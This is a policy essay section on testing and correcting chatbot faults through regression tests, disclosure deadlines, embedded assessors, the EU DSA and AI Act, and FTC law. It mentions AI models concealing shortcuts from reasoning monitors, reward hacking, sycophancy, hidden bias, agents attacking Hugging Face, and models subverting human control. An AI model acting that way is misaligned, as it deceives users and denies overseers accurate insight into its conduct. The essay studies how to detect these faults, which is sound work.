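Even a test that works can't prove there is no bias. If two versions each recommended the chain in exactly 20% of 6,500 answers, a real difference of up to about 1.4 percentage points in either direction would still be plausible. A company should publish that margin instead of just announcing that it found no effect.

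### Tests that stay in place after the fix

Retesting would become routine if the company turned each reported fault into a small set of questions and put them to every later version of the chatbot. Software engineers have long done this with bugs and call it regression testing.

For Google's summaries about liver tests, the set would include the two searches that the *Guardian* reported, rewordings such as "lft reference range", and similar questions about kidney and thyroid tests. It would also include a few harmless questions, such as what a liver test measures, to check whether a new filter was blocking too much. Google would have to run the set on a schedule as well as before each release, because new search results can bring a fault back even if the model hasn't changed.

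OpenAI already checks whether new models repeat factual errors that users flagged, and it used a sycophancy score to train and test GPT-5. But it hasn't committed to blocking a release that fails either test.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied how people and AI agents could share the work of auditing shopping chatbots. They interviewed four practitioners responsible for AI systems. Besides a list of faults, these practitioners needed to know how much an audit had covered and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix.

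AI agents could also help write the rewordings. In an experiment with 71 auditors, Park and colleagues found that the agents' help raised the average success rate of attempts to provoke a fault from 4.0% to 14.2%. The agents' suggestions gave auditors new ideas but sometimes narrowed what they tried next. Auditors also often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes, so a company that used agents throughout could end up with many tests that nobody had properly checked.

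A rule for blocking releases should allow for occasional failures, because even a sound model will have some. Suppose a company has 500 permanent test questions and asks each one 10 times. If 0.5% of a sound model's answers count as failures, through chance or a grader's mistake, it will have about 25 failures in 5,000 answers. A company that blocked a release after any failure would almost never release anything. If it blocked a release only when some question failed at least three times out of 10, it would wrongly stop fewer than one release in 100. This rule would catch a fault that had returned in half of the answers to a question 95% of the time, but it would catch a fault that had returned in a tenth of the answers only 7% of the time. Questions where a rare fault could cause serious harm, such as those about medicine doses, therefore need many more repeats than questions about film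 plots.

A company under pressure to ship could train its model on the permanent tests until it passed them, without removing the underlying fault. Training against a detector can even make a fault harder to find. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts less often, but did not necessarily take fewer.

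The company can reduce this risk by keeping some rewordings away from the engineers who train the model, and by grading the tests with something other than the program that supplies the reward signal. A separate grader matters most for sycophancy, because a model could learn to avoid only the kind of praise that the training grader detects. Hidden questions eventually become known, so someone has to keep writing new ones, preferably from new reports.

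### Public reports with a deadline

Permanent tests depend on the reports they come from, and outsiders who find a fault often can't tell whether anybody has dealt with it. Software security has partly solved this by having researchers report a weakness to the company privately and agree to wait, often 90 days, before publishing it. The company gets time to repair the weakness but can't keep it secret indefinitely.

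A similar system for chatbots would give each report a number and a public outcome. The person who found the fault would supply the exact question, the date, the chatbot's version and how many tries produced the bad answer. By the deadline, the company would have to publish what it thought had gone wrong, what it had changed and how the retest went. To take an invented example, Google might report that the two liver searches in the *Guardian*'s article no longer produced a summary in 50 tries, but that 12 of 20 rewordings still produced one. Readers would then know that Google had fixed the reported searches but not the wider fault, without a journalist having to test other wordings such as "lft".

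Companies have already invited the public to look for faults. Park and colleagues list Twitter's 2021 "bias bounty" for its image-cropping program, an OpenAI feedback contest and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots. These events helped detect faults, but a company that runs one should also have to publish which faults it fixed.

Public incident databases record harm caused by AI systems. They can show that several people have had the same problem, which might have helped Wolf River Electric find other companies that Google's AI had falsely accused. But they rely heavily on news reports, so the number of entries can't show how common a fault is. An entry also doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

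An open reporting system would attract mistaken complaints and attempts to damage competitors. Requiring a repeatable example would remove many of these, but the company would have to repeat the question often enough to catch faults that appear only occasionally. For claims about people, the public entry should leave out the person's name, since a man whom a chatbot falsely called a murderer won't want the accusation in a permanent database.

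The length of the deadline should depend on the fault. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outside assessors to give it time to fix their findings before they publish. That makes sense for a security weakness that criminals could exploit, but much less for a wrong voter registration date, because voters need the correction before registration closes and publishing the error helps no attacker.

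Public reporting would be less effective against hidden sponsorship, because users rarely notice it. It would mainly give people who run paired tests a place to send their results and a deadline for the company to respond.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that give outside assessors access to internal systems. This access could help assessors detect and diagnose problems, because they might be able to read the system prompts, reward signals and launch criteria that outsiders can otherwise only guess at.

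Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organisations.

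The subjects they have agreed to examine are mostly far from the faults that consumers meet:

| Company | Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Alignment, safeguards and attempts to make models misbehave |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in a large training run, and the monitors meant to catch it |
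| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

None of these descriptions mentions factual accuracy or commercial bias. OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That focus leaves out most of what happens when a user asks ChatGPT to recommend a hotel.

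Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to providing such a mechanism. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to find problems such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward). A chatbot that hides a sponsorship deceives its user, and one that flatters people to get better ratings is arguably hacking its reward. Transluce could therefore find either fault, but it hasn't promised to look for them.

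This choice of subjects makes sense because Sam Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI after its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and because a model that escapes human control could do far more damage than one that recommends an expensive flight. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, recommended starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment. It also recommended continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months.

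But an assessor could also check answer independence with little extra work. They could read the instructions given to the model, check whether advertising data reaches ChatGPT's search, and find out whether revenue is a factor when OpenAI chooses between two versions. A paired test can't detect revenue's role in that choice. The assessor could also rerun a sample of OpenAI's permanent tests and compare the results with those OpenAI published.

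The assessors' independence has limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance. Transluce partly agrees with the criticism, saying its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

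The assessors' freedom to publish matters as much as their access to information. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI and controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, though it can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a sponsor had influenced ChatGPT's answers, Apollo would need documents or test results to publish the claim without OpenAI's confirmation. It could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

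The OpenAI pilots are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six at the company. ChatGPT will keep changing after they leave. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that repeatable tests matter alongside access. If assessors leave behind a good set of tests, others can use them the following year to check whether a fault has returned.

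### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

European law may soon give outsiders access that doesn't depend on an invitation from OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms and search engines. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the act, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million (*ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, PPC Land, 2026).

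The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the act's extra duties. OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being, and pay for independent audits. Wrong voting dates and flattery that reinforces a delusion fit these categories quite well. Hidden sponsorship also fits, because the law counts consumer protection among the fundamental rights. Minor factual errors, such as a wrong date for a medieval battle, would hardly qualify.

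The data access rules could be more useful for finding faults. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether OpenAI's measures against them work. Checking those measures could amount to an outside retest. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites by taking away their visitors. Other researchers can get only the data that is public on ChatGPT's interface, which will probably be of little use to them because most conversations are private.

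OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of its ads that shows, among other things, who paid for each ad and when it ran. Researchers could use those dates to look for bias. Suppose a hotel chain starts advertising in March, and ChatGPT then recommends it in 26% of answers instead of 20%. If the rate for similar chains that didn't advertise rose from 20% to 24% over the same months, advertising might explain about 2 of the 6 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than a paired test, because the chain chose when to advertise and may have opened new hotels at the same time. The method also requires someone to have been asking ChatGPT the same hotel questions before March. But it could detect some influence that a paired test misses, such as a new model that favours companies that had started to advertise.

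An archive of declared ads won't list secret payments, so its main use against hidden sponsorship is to test whether companies that openly buy ads also get better treatment in chatbots' answers.

The designation may also not cover all of ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If Stan is right, the rules could cover a biased hotel recommendation when ChatGPT searched the web for it, but not when the model produced the same recommendation without searching. Users would have trouble telling the difference, so the broader reading would protect them better.

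### Incident reports and deceptive advertising

OpenAI also has duties under the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them (PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*). Developers of the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, along with possible corrective measures, so in principle the Act covers both detection and correction.

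In practice, the word "serious" excludes most of the faults discussed here. The Act's definition covers events such as a death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Medical advice that put somebody in hospital could qualify. Excessive praise for a business plan almost certainly wouldn't, and neither would a hotel recommendation that cost a traveller an extra $50, even if a million travellers received it. The Act also imposes a broader duty to monitor systems after release, but that duty applies to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it doesn't normally cover a chatbot that answers general questions. If the threshold for reporting incidents were much lower, the regulator would receive too many reports of minor errors such as wrong dates. Regular reports on how common such faults are, and how that was measured, would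 be more useful than a separate incident report for each one.

American law deals more directly with hidden sponsorship. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Leaving out important information can be enough, so a paid recommendation could break the law even if every statement in it were true. OpenAI's promise of answer independence also gives the FTC something definite to enforce, because the promise would be deceptive if OpenAI sold influence over ChatGPT's answers.

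The FTC can demand contracts, internal messages and instructions to the model, which can prove a payment when the wording of an answer is not enough. But it needs a reason to investigate, and people misled by hidden sponsorship don't know it happened. The first clue would probably have to come from an employee, a disappointed sponsor or a paired test.

Qiu and Mei suggest disclosure for paid influence, competition law for companies that favour their own products, and better security against sellers who manipulate a chatbot from outside. These rules are a poor fit for bias that nobody paid for. Anthropic's models, for example, may have learned to recommend Claude without anyone intending it. An advertising label would make no sense in that case, and Anthropic would have to reduce the preference in training and test again.

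An FTC case can also lead to years of outside checks. The agency's 2011 privacy settlement with Google, over the social network Google Buzz, required independent assessments every two years for 20 years. A settlement over hidden sponsorship could similarly require regular paired tests, with an outside assessor choosing the questions.
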